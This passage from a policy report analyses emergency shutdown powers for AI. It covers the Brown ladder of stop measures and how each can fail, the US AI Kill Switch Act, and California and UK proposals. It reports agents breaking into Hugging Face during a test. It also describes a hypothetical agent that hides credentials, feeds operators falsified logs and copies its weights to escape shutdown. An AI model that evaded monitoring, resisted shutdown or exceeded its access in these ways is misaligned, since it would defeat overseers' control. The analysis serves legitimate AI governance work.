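The model scale's default for level 4 is to start suspending the model within ten minutes, or to use a narrower measure that responders have checked. None of the companies appears to have come close to meeting this default, though they had no such rule to follow and the incidents were rated in hindsight.

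Faster shutdown technology would have made little difference to the harm in these cases. An instant rollback would have cut about one day from the five OpenAI took in April 2025. X could already restrict most users at once. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's later system for halting a model within 35 seconds would not have changed the 27 June decision to let the run continue. The ten-day shutdown still matters because a forgotten copy of a dangerous model could have caused a second incident.

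### How much three cases can prove

The cases show that each stage can cause a serious delay, and that a company can receive a correct warning and still not stop the system. They can't show how often this happens, because all three became famous partly for a slow or incomplete response, and an incident that an operator stops in two minutes may never reach the news.

Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. California's complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, about two thirds of the cases are missing from any study that relies on public reports. The missing cases could be less serious, better handled or more embarrassing than the public ones.

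The timing evidence is also more precise for some incidents than for others. OpenAI published times to the minute for the July 2026 incident but only dates for the April 2025 one, and the Grok timeline depends on what outsiders could see. Differences of a few hours between the incidents are therefore not meaningful.

Stopping the faulty system would not have put many people in danger in any of the three cases. OpenAI could return users to an earlier model, X could switch off one feature, and the ExploitGym agents had no customers. The companies were still slow. A hospital's AI supplier would have to make the same decision knowing that stopping the system could hurt patients, and these incidents give no evidence of how long that would take.

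## Stops ordered or carried out from outside the operator

If an operator can't or won't stop its own system, the stop has to come from a cloud company, a data centre, a network provider, a power company or a government. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, blocked Grok before X restricted its image feature for every user.

### Six measures and why each may fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

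| Rung | Measure | Who carries it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
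| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is itself compromised |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect the site from the network | Network companies and the site's landlord | Authorities must reach many companies, with legal powers that are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

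The first three rungs overlap with the operator's own stop path. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why those rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving staff and feeding them false logs, so a plan that treats the failures as independent will look safer than it is.

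Their main example involves a system that is only moderately dangerous. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

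### Cutting off a data centre's network and power

If the companies involved won't act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order, which takes time.

Disconnecting the network from outside is difficult because a data centre usually has several connections, which different companies may own. Suppose a site has ten, and authorities have an independent 95% chance of closing each one in time. The chance that they close all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the agent may need only one open connection.

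Another problem with cutting the power is that someone must first find the right site. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Axios notes that powerful systems also run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

Backup power may then keep the site running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and carried on with on-site power. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to free grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The same generators would keep the machines running after a power cut meant to stop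 them, unless somebody also shut the generators down, which normally requires the data centre's cooperation or a way into the building.

The biggest obstacle is legal. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently. Officials might get a court order, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. In a national catastrophe, they would probably cut the power without waiting to settle whether it was legal. The legal gap matters more in cases like the rented-machine example, where the danger is serious but not obvious enough to justify ignoring the law.

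### Systems that can move elsewhere

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. If a system can move to other machines before people detect the move and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

A one-terabyte set of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, but running the copy requires suitable machines at the other end, which are harder to get. An agent's harness is much smaller than the model and can run on almost any computer, but if it depends on a hosted model, the model's operator can stop it by ending inference. Power cuts are therefore most useful against a system that has its own copy of the weights and only one place to run them.

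*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines far more extreme options for countering a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. They include a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area. Either could do enormous harm, which is a strong reason to make sure less extreme stops work.

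### The US block on new Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked access to new commercial AI models from Anthropic. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, names the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and gives their advanced hacking abilities as the reason. It says the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down.

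Lieu was promoting a bill to create a new power, so he had an interest in making the existing one look clumsy. But export law does seem a poor fit, because its main purpose is to control which foreign recipients can get a technology, not to decide whether a model is safe for anyone to use.

The block also differed from the stops on Brown's ladder because it was a response to what the models could do, not to a system that had escaped control, and the developer could still carry out an order. It is therefore evidence that a government can stop a hosted model when the company can comply, but not that it could stop one whose operator refuses or has lost control.

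### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the text of the bill, applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

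- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The list doesn't include sub-agents, scheduled jobs or credentials. "Shut down" could cover them, but a company might meet the requirement with a control that leaves an agent's copied keys working.

The bill also describes a graded response, which it calls "deployment corrections", a term taken from O'Brien and colleagues, who used it for their own. The measures are throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only requires the Secretary to consider this framework when writing the rules, although Lieu's press release says the bill would "establish" it.

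### What counts as a covered incident

The government could order a stop only after deciding that a **covered incident** had occurred. This means any of the following, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
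- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second of these requires any harm, so the others can work as triggers before harm occurs. The harm threshold is high, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Ten deaths is level 5 on the model scale for operators. The two figures imply $10 million per death, the same rate that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

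Loss of control, by contrast, has no minimum severity. The bill's examples include a system that alters its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission. Read literally, that example could cover a coding agent that edits its own permissions file to finish a harmless task. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days. A better definition would cover only incidents in which the system gains significant access, resists a stop or puts people at risk.

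### Would the July incident count?

The bill's text probably covers neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Anthropic case, although Lieu's press release says it addresses the problems caused by both. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters almost certainly didn't know about it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was excluded. The government could reply that an attack on another company's live systems happens outside a test, even if the agents began inside one. The government's reading makes more sense, because the exclusion is presumably there to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely. But OpenAI would still have an argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and leaves "other structured testing"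 undefined.

If the exclusion didn't apply, the attack would probably qualify as a loss of control. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, and breaking into another company was not a goal OpenAI had set.

The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earns $500 million from it, and the system under test had no customers. A court might count all of OpenAI's models together, but on a narrow reading the bill does not cover a developer's unreleased models, even though these may be the developer's most capable. The Secretary could change this by rule, because the bill lets the department update its definitions every year.

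The Anthropic case fits even less well, because a strong ability to hack is not a covered incident. The bill's emergency power would not have let the government block the models unless they had also done something on the list.

### The order, the appeal and the penalties

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The government would then check compliance, for instance through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

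The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no defined way to get the order lifted.

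Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the $20 million maximum, a company that earns $500 million a year from its system would owe that amount after 25 days. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine is about 15% of a day's revenue, so paying it might be cheaper than stopping.

The bill requires companies to have a shutdown capability but not to practise using it. At the rate of 0.2 hidden faults a year assumed earlier, a stop that nobody has tested for three years has about a 45% chance of containing a fault (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶). Under the bill, a company also isn't penalised for a "technical defect" if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company could find out during an emergency that its stop doesn't work, repair it a month later and owe nothing. The Secretary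 could close most of this gap by requiring regular drills in the rules.

### California's order and recommendations

California may move sooner than Congress. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. He had just rejected a tougher law, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The proposals for the experts to consider included a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). Another proposal was to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face attack.

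California's recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

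Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Requiring a demonstration is a clear improvement on the federal bill, but a single demonstration would be little evidence that the stop still works a year later.

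The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose and hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who certifies an emergency stop would face the same pressure.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Defining an emergency will probably be the hardest part. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the governance blog Bureau of AI, points out that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would justify an order.

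### Other US bills and the UK amendments

The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House outlined on 19 November, would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI makes the same criticism of that phrase. The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models and add civil penalties for near misses. Neither had become law by early December.

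In Britain, members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The proposal would allow a whole data centre to be shut down as a last resort, according to a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026, *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*). Shutting down a data centre is on rung 4 or higher of Brown's ladder, and the US Kill Switch Act doesn't reach rung 4.

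The British government tabled its own amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the stated purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Much of the detail is due to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, so the amendment alone did not settle whether Britain will have the power to shut down data centres.

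### Who should hold the switch

The main argument for giving governments the power to stop AI systems is that companies have a conflict of interest. The company that would lose money from a stop decides whether to make it, while much of the harm falls on others. Alondra Nelson, one of California's experts, accuses the industry of "a cavalier attitude toward risk" in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The incidents at OpenAI and X give this argument some support, because both companies had warnings and kept their systems running. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but that is little evidence about who should be able to order its use.

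Supporters also argue that a clear legal power would be faster than improvising. It would be faster than going to court or borrowing an export law, but the government would still have to learn about the incident first. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until the attack was over, so no official could have ordered it to stop them in time. A government power is more useful against a company that refuses to act than against a fast incident. For fast incidents, the operator's own stop has to work, perhaps automatically. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems.

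Critics fear that a government could use a safety order to punish a company it dislikes or to silence a service before an election. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same department would declare the incident, issue the order and hear the first appeal. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which protects security details but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. The report to Congress and the right to go to court would offer some protection against misuse.

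The bill doesn't require a judge to approve an order in advance. If a court would take 24 hours to decide, the earlier figures for the bank's payment agent imply that acting at once is better than waiting when the alarm has more than about a 5% chance of being real. If the stop costs $200,000 an hour instead of $20,000, that threshold rises to about 50%. These figures account only for mistakes, and the risk of deliberate misuse is a separate reason to involve a judge. A reasonable compromise is to let an order take effect immediately but expire after perhaps three days unless a court extends it.

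The bill handles the objection that stops cause disruption worst. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the text doesn't tell the Secretary to weigh the harm that the stop itself would do. This is like applying the stopping rule with *h* but without *c*. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but somebody also needs to consider the risk to a hospital, for example, when issuing a specific order.

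*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a kill switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company and gives officials the authority to order their use. The company's controls are still a target, but the bill doesn't create a single switch for the whole industry. The disaster would be a serious worry if the government had its own remote control over every large model, because an attacker could steal it.

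No government power covers every case. An order can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a US order may have no effect on a data centre abroad. Even inside the United States, the Kill Switch Act might not cover Brown's example, because the mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from its agent, the developer has no control over it, and the bill gives the government no emergency power over the data centre, the network companies or the power supply. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.
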